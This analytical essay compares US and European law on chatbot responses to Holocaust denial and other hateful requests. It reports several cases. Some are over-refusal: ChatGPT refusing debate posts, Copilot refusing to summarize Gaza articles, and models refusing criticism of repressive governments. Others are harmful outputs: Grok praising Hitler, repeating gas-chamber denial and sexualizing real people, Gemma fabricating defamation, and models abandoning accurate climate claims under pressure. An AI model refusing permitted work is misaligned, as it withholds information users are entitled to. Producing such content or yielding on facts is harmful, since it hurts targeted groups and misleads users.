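In 1985, Danish television journalist Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed three members of a racist youth group called the Greenjackets, who said on a Sunday news program that Black people were not human. Danish courts convicted the three for their remarks and fined Jersild for helping to spread them.

In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994) the Strasbourg court considered the remarks unprotected but ruled, by twelve votes to seven, that Denmark had violated Article 10 by convicting the journalist, Jersild. It looked at the broadcast as a whole. The presenter had introduced the item as part of a public discussion of racism, and Jersild had distanced himself from his guests and contradicted some of what they said, for instance by pointing out that Black people held important jobs. He had not told viewers that racial hatred is immoral, dangerous and illegal, but the court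 thought he didn't need to in a short news item.

Jersild's rebuttals helped him because they were evidence of the program's purpose. The judges did not ask whether he had changed any viewer's mind, whereas an American court asks whether more speech could undo the harm. The test in Jersild's case is easier to meet, since a speaker can show his purpose even to an audience that ignores him.

German law protects similar uses by statute. Its denial offence does not apply to material that serves civic education, research, teaching, art or reporting on current or historical events. A chatbot that sets out the deniers' claims and refutes them would easily qualify. A neutral account might too, given that *Jersild* did not require an explicit warning. But the judges in *Jersild* relied heavily on the role of the press, and might not give the same latitude to a company whose software wrote the text.

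### Counterspeech as a supplement

European institutions recommend counterspeech as well as punishment. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours, remove illegal posts, and identify and promote "independent counter-narratives". In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code into the DSA's framework. The revised code keeps the fast review of complaints and the work with civil society groups to raise awareness.

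The Council of Europe, the human-rights organization behind the Convention, ranks remedies by the severity of the speech in its 2022 recommendation on combating hate speech, CM/Rec(2022)16. It assigns the most serious speech to criminal law and the next level to civil or administrative law. For speech that is hurtful but not serious enough to restrict, it recommends responses such as counterspeech and education. A 2015 recommendation from the Council's anti-racism commission would allow criminal penalties only where "no other, less restrictive, measure would be effective".

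That last condition closely resembles American strict scrutiny, but it is only advisory. A defendant in France cannot defeat a denial charge by showing that historians have already refuted him.

### How the DSA works

The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. It creates no speech offences of its own, so Holocaust denial is illegal content where national law makes it so. A service that operates across the EU has to deal with 27 sets of national rules.

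Under the DSA, a hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, must give people an easy way to report illegal content. The service is generally not liable for what users store until it knows the content is illegal, and a precise enough report counts as knowledge. It must then act quickly or lose its protection. If it removes something, it must tell the user why. Governments may not order a service to monitor everything its users store.

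Very large services have further duties. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can become a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE) when the Commission designates it as one. Under Article 34, it must then "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that arise from its design, its functioning or the way people use it, in the words quoted by Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Systemic risks fall into four groups:

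- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as human dignity, non-discrimination and freedom of expression;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence.

Only the first group requires content to be illegal, so a lawful falsehood about a minority or an election can still count toward the second or third. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, ranked the EU second of six jurisdictions, behind the United States, for protecting speech in generative AI. However, they criticized these provisions on systemic risk as "poorly defined" and also objected to the EU's broad hate-speech rules.

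Article 35 requires the service to reduce the risks it finds with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The listed examples include changing a service's design, terms, moderation and algorithms, and giving users more information. Refusal and rebuttal by a chatbot are not among them. A company could try to satisfy Article 35 by training its model to decline requests for racist propaganda, to correct racist claims, or to do both.

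The DSA gives companies a reason to avoid over-refusal. Article 34 treats harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, and Article 35 requires companies to pay particular attention to how their countermeasures affect fundamental rights. A model that refused every question about the Holocaust might spread less denial, but it would also keep accurate history from pupils and teachers, and its developer would have to include that harm in its risk assessment. The DSA doesn't specify how many wrongly refused questions would outweigh one antisemitic answer.

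The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Its investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

### Text that no user wrote

The DSA treats harmful speech as a post that one person writes, a company stores or displays, and other people see. Chatbot answers fit this model badly because the company's own software writes them. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), legal scholar Tobias Mast considers it reasonable to bring ChatGPT under the DSA but notes that some provisions "do not fit perfectly" because the law's drafters had third-party content in mind.

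Platforms escape liability for users' posts because the users wrote them. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that classifying a chatbot as a platform would imply that its output is someone else's material, and OpenAI might then claim the same protection. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University says the law presumes that an intermediary is neutral about the content it carries, but a model that composes an answer may be doing something closer to editing.

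Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the customized chatbots they build, known as custom GPTs. This is persuasive for stored material, since the company can receive a complaint about a custom GPT that spreads denial and take it down. It is less persuasive for an answer the model generates, because the user supplied only the question.

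Complaints are also a weak tool against generated text. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page provides a form for reporting illegal content and says that a report may lead to removal or restriction. But removing one illegal answer from a chat leaves the model able to write it again for the next person who asks. To prevent that, the developer has to change the model or add a filter, which is the kind of work Articles 34 and 35 require.

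### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first generative AI service to fall under the DSA's strictest duties. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's figure of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has since published a higher figure, 185.6 million for the six months to September 30.

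The harder question was whether ChatGPT is a search engine. The DSA defines one as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

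It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In Stan's example, a request for the names of local election candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, although misinformation could surface there too. Bassini notes that the Commission based its decision on the number of people using ChatGPT's search but designated "ChatGPT" without qualification. The Commission had not published its full reasoning when Leibniz-HBI discussed the decision in early September.

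Two arguments would bring ordinary chat within the DSA's rules. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", and that the chat function may be one of these systems. Lorente and Gardhouse would treat even a chatbot with no web access as a search engine, because people use it for the same purpose and its training compressed much of the internet into it. The first argument seems stronger because it relies on words already in the DSA, while the second stretches "searches of, in principle, all websites" to cover a model that doesn't visit any websites.

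This dispute affects harmful prompts because ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some prompts and not others. When two users ask what Holocaust deniers argue, one may get an answer drawn from current websites and the other an answer based only on the model's training. If the designation covered only search, the DSA's strictest duties would apply to the first answer and not the second. A request for a Holocaust-denial leaflet needs no search, so those duties could cover the most harmful text of this kind less clearly than they cover search-based answers.

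From January, OpenAI will have to assess its risks every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on them, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains. The law firm expects this to be demanding for AI companies, whose models change far more often than an ordinary search engine. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance. Approved researchers will be able to request its data, which they might use to find out how often ChatGPT rebuts hateful claims from real users. Outsiders can otherwise only estimate this with test prompts.

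### Grok and the two sets of complaints

Grok came under the DSA through X, the social network that displays its replies. X was already a very large online platform (VLOP), so the Commission did not need to decide what kind of service a chatbot is. The cases against X and xAI concern both hateful speech and sexual images, and the complaints about images have advanced much further than those about speech.

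The hate-speech record begins in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". On September 19 the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, partly about this antisemitic material, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. Such a request is an early step and does not involve a finding of guilt.

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Paris prosecutor added the post to a criminal investigation of X that had begun that summer over suspicions about the platform's algorithm. The Associated Press reported that Grok wrote in later posts that its reply was wrong and cited evidence that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at the camp.

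An American court weighing a ban might have treated that correction as an example of counterspeech working, but the French investigation continued. *Jersild* suggests one reason why a later correction carries less weight in Europe. Jersild's objections were part of the broadcast that contained the racist remarks, so every viewer got both, while people who had read Grok's first reply may never have seen the second. The French law punishes someone who disputes the Nazi crimes, and a chatbot is not a person, so prosecutors would still have to attribute Grok's words to the company or to people there.

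On February 3, 2026, French police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists Holocaust denial and sexualized images of women and children among the inquiry's subjects. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), Musk had not appeared for questioning in April. The prosecutor asked the judges to place him, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage before any decision on a trial. Musk had called the original accusations "politically motivated" in July 2025. Reuters mentions child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes but not Holocaust denial, so it is unclear how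 much attention the judges are giving the Auschwitz post.

The European Commission's formal investigation of Grok mainly concerns images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. On January 26, 2026, the Commission began examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists manipulated sexual images, possible child sexual abuse material and gender-based violence. It also refers to illegal content in general, which could include hate speech, but it doesn't mention antisemitism or Holocaust denial.

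In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, but not over Grok's answers.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed the Grok case on December 3, 2026, while it was still undecided. Vergnolle found that X had filed three yearly risk reports without assessing Grok. She thinks X had no excuse, because Grok is either part of X's service or one of its "related systems". The DSA may also cover ChatGPT's ordinary chat as a "related system", so a ruling against X could settle part of OpenAI's position. Vergnolle also doubts that the Commission can deal with disputed harms if it fails in this case, where the illegality is least in doubt. A hate-speech case would be harder to bring, since officials would have to decide what a statement meant and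 whether its context excused it.

### What European law reaches

The man who tells a chatbot that the Holocaust is an invention (A) commits no denial offence as long as the chat stays private, but he may commit one if he posts the same words publicly to Grok on X. European law lets the developer choose how the model responds, and a rebuttal carries no legal risk. A model that agreed with him in private would probably not break the denial laws either. But if a model on a very large service habitually agreed with deniers, the service would have to assess and reduce that systemic risk.

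The user who asks what deniers argue (B) can legally do so, and a model can legally explain the arguments for educational purposes. Including the evidence against the arguments makes that purpose clear. If Grok replied publicly on X and presented the claims as true, the reply could count as denial.

The two legal systems differ most over the leaflet (C). Posting it online would be a crime in France and very probably in Germany, where even producing denial material in order to distribute it is a crime. The developer's criminal liability is less certain, because German law requires an accomplice to act with intent, and a developer rarely knows what its model is writing for any one user. But a company that knew its model wrote such leaflets on request, and did nothing about it, would find it hard to defend itself under German law or the DSA.

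German law also protects the survivor (D) from some messages that don't threaten violence. Since 2021 it has been a crime there to send a member of certain groups, including religious and ethnic ones, unsolicited material that degrades the group or the recipient for belonging to it, even if no one else sees the message. An American court might tolerate some of these messages.

The law on the attack plan (E) is much the same on both continents. Planning an attack can itself be a crime, and so can knowingly helping with one. A 2017 EU counterterrorism directive also requires member states to punish anyone who teaches another person to make explosives or weapons, knowing that the learner intends to use the skill in a terrorist attack.

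## The case for engagement

American and European law both leave a developer free to decide whether its model argues with a Holocaust denier or refuses to engage. The people who argue most directly that chatbots refuse too often are Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, the executive director and a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They want AI companies to adopt a "free-speech culture", which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues define as a model's "willingness to foster open dialogue and engage diverse perspectives". They don't claim that companies have a legal duty to do this, and they distrust regulators who try to control what models say. In July 2026 their think tank objected on First Amendment grounds to a policy the US Federal Trade Commission was considering against AI systems that suppress accurate information.

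Nadine Strossen's argument for answering hate speech instead of banning it is about people, not chatbots, and her aim is slightly different. She wants people to oppose hateful ideas, while Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt mainly want users to be able to get the arguments they ask for. Between them they supply most of the material for five arguments:

1. People have an interest in hearing ideas of all kinds and judging for themselves. A refusal keeps a lawful idea from someone who asked for it. So a developer needs a good reason to have its model refuse.
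2. Words like "hate" and "misinformation" have no settled meaning. A model that follows rules written in those words will turn away people who want to discuss live political questions. So developers should write narrow rules, and their models should engage wherever those rules don't clearly apply.
3. A few companies' chatbots now stand between a great many people and what they read and write. When one of these companies decides that its model will refuse a topic, it decides for all its users. So it should refuse less readily than a small publisher might.
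4. A refusal leaves the user's false belief unanswered, and he may take it to a source that confirms it. So the model should answer the belief.
5. People who are willing to rebut hateful claims are few, and they get tired. A model can answer every user at once and doesn't lose patience. So developers should use it for this.

### The user's interest in hearing ideas

The counterspeech doctrine depends on listeners, who can weigh only the ideas that reach them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, applies this to chatbots, arguing from Supreme Court decisions that Americans have a right to encounter ideas "regardless of source", so it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise finds that limits on AI can raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human readers and listeners. Calvet-Bademunt says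 in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that if companies heavily restrict the answers to his questions, they harm "the diversity of perspective I can obtain".

With chatbots, the listener requests the speech himself, a situation Brandeis did not have to consider. A hateful post on social media reaches people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot user usually sees hateful text only if he asks for it. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt conclude that chatbots' rules should be looser than those of social media platforms.

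Barthold's paper also shows a limit to the legal version of this argument. He thinks the First Amendment protects both a company's choices about training data and guardrails and the user's right to receive the results. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accept that companies have their own freedom of expression. The user's interest is therefore something for a developer to weigh, but the user can't enforce it.

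### Vague rules

Justice Kennedy feared that officials given power over offensive speech would use it against dissenters. The corresponding fear about companies is that outsiders cannot tell how much speech their rules prohibit. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) examines the policies of six chatbots. Google banned "content that promotes or encourages hatred". Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, banned "content that may spread misinformation" without defining misinformation. Cohere's definition of misinformation included harmful false claims about "government policies, or public figures", which could protect an official version of events from criticism.

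They then asked the chatbots for what they call "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial views that may hurt members of a group but aren't intended to harm them. For example, they asked for a Facebook post saying that transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's tournaments, and another saying that they should not. Four of the five chatbots that gave usable results wrote the first post. None wrote the second, although 69% of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll thought athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender. OpenAI's own tool for checking prompts against its policies flagged only one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT refused eight.

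Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran a small test, submitting each prompt once, and they call the results anecdotal. Companies have since replaced all the models tested, and by late 2025 the think tank found that outright refusal had become rare. Its remaining complaint is that the written rules were still vague, so a company that has quietly loosened its model can tighten it again without notice.

Vague rules also make it easier for politicians to pressure a company, because the company can't show that it is following a clear standard. Mchangama describes a Senate hearing at which a Google executive explained that language models sometimes generate false information. Google's model Gemma had generated defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn, who replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Google had a decent reason to act,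 since the stories were false and about a real person. But Congress had passed no law, so a court had no statute to test against the First Amendment.

### Refusal at scale

American free-speech law has no close counterpart to the argument from scale. Even a widely read newspaper may reject an article. The closest parallel is Justice Powell's observation in *Gertz* that some people lack access to "the channels of effective communication".

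Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt think the size of AI companies still matters. In 2024 they found no reliable market shares for chatbots but thought it safe to assume that the market was concentrated, because only a few firms had the necessary computers and the means to reach customers. Companies were also building the same models into search engines, email and word processors. In a 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues called generative AI a "mediating layer" and warned that chatbots could become "algorithmic gatekeepers". About one in five US voters has asked a chatbot about elections or politics, according to a survey that Calvet-Bademunt cited before the 2026 midterms. The 2025 report accepts strict controls on customer-service chatbots, though, since people don't use them to explore ideas.

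The argument is strongest when all the major models refuse the same thing, as they did with the post about women's tournaments. It is weaker when only one refuses, because most users can use another. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize two published pieces on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, and refused again when she tried later, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave her the summaries. El Touny asks what would happen to someone whose employer or country allows only Copilot, and that person does have a real complaint.

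If a company can entrench an orthodoxy by having its model refuse a topic, it can also do so by having the model argue the same side with every user, whereas the doctrine expects many different people to reply to a speaker. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recognize this problem and use the term "soft moderation" for answers that argue against what the user requested. The problem is minor where the evidence is as one-sided as it is on the Holocaust, but serious on the origin of COVID-19, where a confident model could lead millions of people to think an open question is settled.

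### The belief that a refusal leaves alone

*Is counterspeech the best answer to bad speech?*, by Strossen and Lukianoff, gives the classic form of this argument. Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE, writes that silence "allows bad ideas to spread without being challenged". Strossen adds that even the harshest regime can't eliminate the supply of hateful speech, so people who oppose it should try to reduce demand by persuading others not to heed it.

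She replies to skeptics that the effectiveness of counterspeech should be compared with that of censorship, not with perfection. She cites the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, which judged counterspeech "much more likely to be effective" against intolerance than hate-speech laws. The commission largely supports her case, though it would still allow criminal penalties where nothing milder would work.

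She also argues that if words have little effect, hate speech does too little harm to justify a ban, and if words are powerful, they can do good as well as harm. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because words may be better at doing damage than at repairing it, as with threats. It works better for false beliefs, which people can both acquire and lose through argument.

Brandeis objected to censorship as "enforced silence", but a chatbot that refuses a request only withholds a reply. The user can still say what he likes. To show that withholding a reply matters, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt add that refusals can "push users toward chatbots that specialize in generating hateful content". They give no evidence that this happens often. It seems more likely with a committed denier than with a student, who can look in an encyclopedia.

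If the argument succeeds, it supports rebuttal, not every kind of engagement. A model that agrees with a denier also leaves his belief unchallenged, and probably strengthens it. Strossen makes this point about people in Claremont McKenna College's *Leading censorship opponent says First Amendment advocates must also speak against hate*, where she says that opponents of censorship have "an especially strong moral responsibility" to oppose hatred.

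### An opponent who never tires

Critics of counterspeech often object that it puts the work on the people whom hate speech attacks. Strossen answers that everyone should share the work. But few people have the time or patience to take one stranger after another through the evidence that the gas chambers existed. A chatbot can have many of these conversations at once.

A chatbot also replies within seconds to the man who made the claim and can address the particular document or photograph that convinced him, which a pamphlet for the general public may not mention.

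No human speaker in the American cases could do this, so the case for counterspeech is stronger for chatbots than for those speakers. Experiments like the ADL's offer encouraging evidence that users change their minds. The argument also requires a model to keep to its position, which the 15 models that gave up accurate claims about the climate failed to do, despite their patience.

### Answering the denier and the student

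Nearly all of the case for engagement supports rebutting the man who calls the Holocaust an invention (A). Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues say that human-rights standards don't require a company to endorse false information. They think a model can reasonably answer a factual question with "the most reliable information or range of views available". For the Holocaust, that means the documents and the testimony.

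The user who asks what deniers argue (B) has an even stronger claim to an answer, because he wants knowledge that is harmless in itself. A model can also answer him and correct the deniers' claims in the same reply. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments. Pi used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to explain why they were wrong, and the researchers still counted the reply as acceptable. By that standard, a model could give the student a short account of denial and a long refutation.

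### What its defenders concede

These writers all think a model should refuse some requests. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama say that chatbots must not produce bomb-making manuals or strategies for school shootings, and that no one wants them to help users create weapons or malware. By that standard, a model should refuse to help with the attack plan (E). The 2025 report calls safeguards against incitement to violence and criminal activity "both natural and necessary".

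The messages to the survivor (D) get less attention, but the concessions cover them too. FIRE says laws should prohibit using AI for fraud or harassment. Strossen accepts restrictions on speech that directly and imminently poses specific, serious harm, under what she calls the emergency principle. A user who tells the model he wants to intimidate a named woman has specified both the harm and its victim.

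They also concede that speech outside these exceptions can hurt people. Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff write in their 2026 book that hateful rhetoric and unverified claims "can carry real harms" (quoted in Conklin, *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*), but they think the alternatives to free speech are worse.

### Writing the leaflet

The case for engagement is weakest for the leaflet (C). An interest in hearing ideas is satisfied once the user knows what deniers claim and why they are wrong. Writing the leaflet would teach him nothing more about those claims, but it would give him a finished text that may persuade other people. It also wouldn't rebut anything, so the arguments about unanswered beliefs and tireless opponents don't support his request.

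Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that most limits on hate speech, if society needs them, belong in the systems that publish text, not in the chatbot that drafts it. This principle seems to cover the leaflet. FIRE similarly objects to blocking speech "before it's even created". A draft that stays on the user's computer hurts nobody, and a social network can still take it down if he posts it.

To support this, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama use the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to deciding when hateful speech is serious enough to be a crime. It lists six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's status, his intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. They reason that spread and harm are more remote when a chatbot replies to one person. That is true of the student's question, but the man who wants a leaflet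 has said he will post it online. The content, his intent and the planned audience are all clear before the model writes anything, so their test counts against him.

The human-rights law they use as a benchmark doesn't clearly help him either. The UN Human Rights Committee says that governments may not impose general bans on mistaken interpretations of past events. Yet in 1996 it found that France had not violated Robert Faurisson's right to free expression by convicting him for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews.

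The think tank did not test anything like this leaflet either. Its researchers chose subjects that people still debate, and Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt say they did not ask for "hate speech denigrating any side or group". They distinguish "soft" hate speech from the "hard-core" kind, which aims to dehumanize a community or create hostility toward it, though they admit there is no clear line between the two. Holocaust denial is usually hard-core, since it accuses Jews of inventing the murder of their own families.

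A better reply on the leafleteer's behalf is that people have good reasons to draft views they don't hold. A student debater has to argue whichever side she draws. A lawyer writes out the other side's best argument to find its weaknesses. A teacher may want an example of propaganda for a class to analyze, and Strossen reports research in which preparing people for disinformation works better than correcting it afterward. Novelists need their bigoted characters to sound convincing. Comedians need latitude too. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, Mchangama and Jules White point out that leading AI systems label Lenny Bruce's routines "harmful". Police arrested Bruce for obscenity, but he is now one of the most admired figures in stand-up.

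Some people believe what they want to post. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama grant that refusing to write their Facebook posts might slightly slow the spread of contentious content and limit polarization. But they think the harms are greater, because refusal restricts users' autonomy, shuts out people with widely held views and makes it harder for others to empathize with them.

A blanket rule against writing leaflets would be a bad one, because it would apply even to a dissident who wants a pamphlet against a dictator, and who has the best claim of anyone to help with persuasive writing. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested ten models with requests for material criticizing governments and their leaders. It found the models more than twice as likely to refuse when the leader or government was repressive. According to PBS's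 *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the Board could not determine why, but suggested that biases in the training data and companies' concern about risk and liability might be causes.

These examples make a strong case for drafting one-sided text on subjects that people really dispute, provided the model will do it for both sides. They make a much weaker case for drafting Holocaust denial. Debating societies don't set it as a motion. The model can give the teacher a specimen with the falsehoods marked, which suits a lesson better than a clean copy, and it can give the novelist a scene in which the denier speaks and somebody answers him. A satirist wants readers to laugh at the denier, so a straight leaflet is no use to her. None of them needs the persuasive, ready-to-post text that the man in C asked for. An advocate of engagement who defends writing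 it for him has to rely on platforms to take it down, or on strangers to find its readers and answer it.

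## The case for refusal

Answering a hateful leaflet falls first to the people it attacks, because they have the most reason to notice it. The legal scholars and philosophers who object to this mostly wrote about laws, before chatbots were common, and several want the state to punish hateful speech. A developer whose model declines a request does far less than that, so their arguments don't need to be as strong to justify a refusal.

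### The cost of answering

The law professor Mari Matsuda begins with a Black family in a coffee shop in a small Texas town. A white man puts a card on their table saying that the Ku Klux Klan has just paid them a visit, and the family leaves. They were free to stay and argue, but the card contained no claim to refute, and a reply might have brought on the violence the card hinted at.

Matsuda (1989), in *Public Response to Racist Speech*, calls tolerance of hate speech "a psychic tax imposed on those least able to pay". She reports that people have quit jobs, given up their education, left their homes and cut back their own speech to avoid racist hate messages. She changed her own behavior in Perth, Australia, in 1987, after finding posters on telephone poles that read "Asians Out or Racial War". She spoke to clerks and cab drivers in her most educated accent and didn't object when someone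 overcharged her. A country that relies on counterspeech to remedy hate speech may therefore hear less from the people who know most about the harm.

Matsuda built on Richard Delgado's 1982 article "Words That Wound", which proposed that victims of racial insults should be able to sue. Delgado gathered evidence of the damage, including high blood pressure, loss of self-worth and particular harm to children. Matsuda also wanted criminal and administrative penalties for a narrow class of racist speech. *Let Them Talk*, a review in The New Republic, ranks both articles among the three most widely cited and influential papers in favor of regulating racist speech.

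People outside the target group could share the work of answering harmful speech, but they often don't know it has happened. Matsuda cites a news report from the University of Maryland, where four-fifths of Black students had heard of racist incidents but two-thirds of white students had not.

Hateful text already takes less time to write than to answer, and a chatbot that writes it widens the gap. Someone who wants a denial leaflet gets it in seconds, while a historian may need an afternoon to trace its false quotations and answer them. Another chatbot could help her draft the reply, but only after somebody has found the leaflet and shown it to her.

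The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre (2017) agrees that it is unfair to leave targets to answer hate speech, and they seldom respond to hate speakers directly. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, he argues that public officials should respond, along with private groups that the state supports. He gives an example from the French Senate in 2015. David Rachline, a senator from the far-right National Front, attacked justice minister Christiane Taubira for advocating humane treatment of criminals. She replied that his party was always looking for scapegoats and promised to keep it out of power, and most of the Senate stood to applaud her.

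Private groups have also tried to counter racist speech. Alkiviadou describes a campaign by Criola, a Brazilian organization that copied racist online comments onto billboards in the neighborhoods they came from. Videos show some passersby apologizing.

Lepoutre's proposal would spare targets much of the work of answering abuse, but they would still have to read it. The proposal also depends on somebody in authority hearing about the speech. Taubira could answer Rachline because they were in the same chamber, but a minister is unlikely to see a leaflet that circulates in a private messaging group.

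### The assurance of equal standing

Oliver Wendell Holmes saw no immediate danger in a "silly" leaflet by an unknown man. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron challenged that confidence in his 2009 Holmes Lectures. In *Dignity and Defamation*, he grants that a modern government is strong enough to withstand leaflets, but denies that the same is true of minorities, whose acceptance as equal citizens he considers recent and fragile.

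Waldron is concerned with harm to *assurance*, his term for the background confidence that lets a Muslim father in a decent society take his family for a walk without wondering whether people will insult them or turn them away. Nobody needs to put up a sign saying that Muslims are welcome. Waldron compares assurance to street lighting, which benefits everyone who goes out. Unlike lighting, which a company can supply, assurance exists only as long as millions of people refrain from damaging it.

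Then posters appear that call Muslims terrorists and demand their deportation. The police may still protect the family and shopkeepers may still serve them, but the father now has to think about where it is safe to walk. The posters also show other bigots that others share their views. Waldron quotes Frank Collin, who led the Nazis planning to march in Skokie and hoped that "fierce anti-Semites" would "come out of the woodwork".

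None of this requires the posters to persuade anybody. A Holocaust survivor who finds a denial leaflet in her mailbox knows it is false. She also learns that someone nearby wanted her to have it, and she can't tell how many of her neighbors agree with him. Waldron worries most about printed and posted material because it stays in view. He doesn't claim that banning it would reduce discrimination or reform bigots.

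Lepoutre accepts this account of the harm but thinks an official answer can repair it. A person who has just read that the country doesn't want him can't settle the matter by insisting that it does, but a minister can, because she speaks for the country. Her answer also shows everyone that the bigots are isolated, whereas a ban only hides them.

Waldron finds official billboards about justice "creepy" and thinks assurance works best when nobody has to express it. Lepoutre answers that racism exists and that governments should say so. Both have a point. Once a leaflet has gone around, a public condemnation helps the survivor, but she would have been better off never needing it.

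A chatbot in a private conversation can't offer Lepoutre's kind of counterspeech because it has no standing to speak for the survivor's country, but its developer can still avoid supplying the leaflet.

### Harm in the act of speaking

Some philosophers of language argue that hateful speech can do harm simply by being spoken, before anyone has time to answer. They start from J. L. Austin's observation that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. For example, someone who says "I hereby give you my gold pen" gives the pen away by saying so.

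In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Rae Langton (2026) develops the idea using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between two kinds of rules. Some rules set out what people may or must do, as the law against theft does. Others give people powers. The law of wills, for example, lets a person leave her house to a friend, but her will has no effect if she ignores the procedure. Langton thinks social rules are also of these two kinds and that speech helps create them. Racist speech might make it acceptable to mistreat a group, or it might take away the group's power to do things with words.

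Philosophers call the loss of that power *silencing*. Mary Kate McGowan's *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal* discusses the argument by Langton and Jennifer Hornsby that pornography silences women. Suppose a man has learned from pornography that women say "no" without meaning it. When a woman says "no" to him, he doesn't recognize it as a refusal, so it doesn't function as one.

Holocaust denial could work in a similar way. Deniers claim that Jews made the genocide up, so a reader who already believes the leaflet will take a survivor's testimony, the best reply to it, as part of the lie.

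Ishani Maitra responds to the objection that an ordinary bigot, unlike a judge sentencing a defendant, has no authority to make rules for anybody. She argues that people can acquire authority when others go along with them. Suppose some friends are slow to plan a hiking trip until one of them starts assigning tasks. Nobody objects, so he is now in charge. Maitra then imagines a man on a crowded subway car who calls an Arab woman a terrorist and tells her to go home while everyone else watches in silence. By letting him continue, the other passengers may give him the authority to rank her beneath them.

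McGowan thinks the man may not need authority. A remark can change what is acceptable in a conversation, just as moving a chess piece changes what the opponent may do next. In one of her examples, two men at work talk crudely about a woman one of them has slept with, which makes it acceptable, there and then, to degrade women. Cousens (2023), in *Solving the Authority Problem*, defends a solution based on this analysis against doubts McGowan herself later raised.

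If these accounts are right, a reply has to come quickly, and Brandeis's condition, "if there be time", may be met for only a few seconds. Lepoutre discusses Langton's example of the remark "Even blacks would do that job". The speaker treats it as already accepted that Black people are lazy, and the conversation will continue on that basis unless a listener objects. Asking at once what the speaker means by "even" can stop this. An objection a week later is much less useful, and McGowan argues that such changes to a conversation are easier to make than to reverse.

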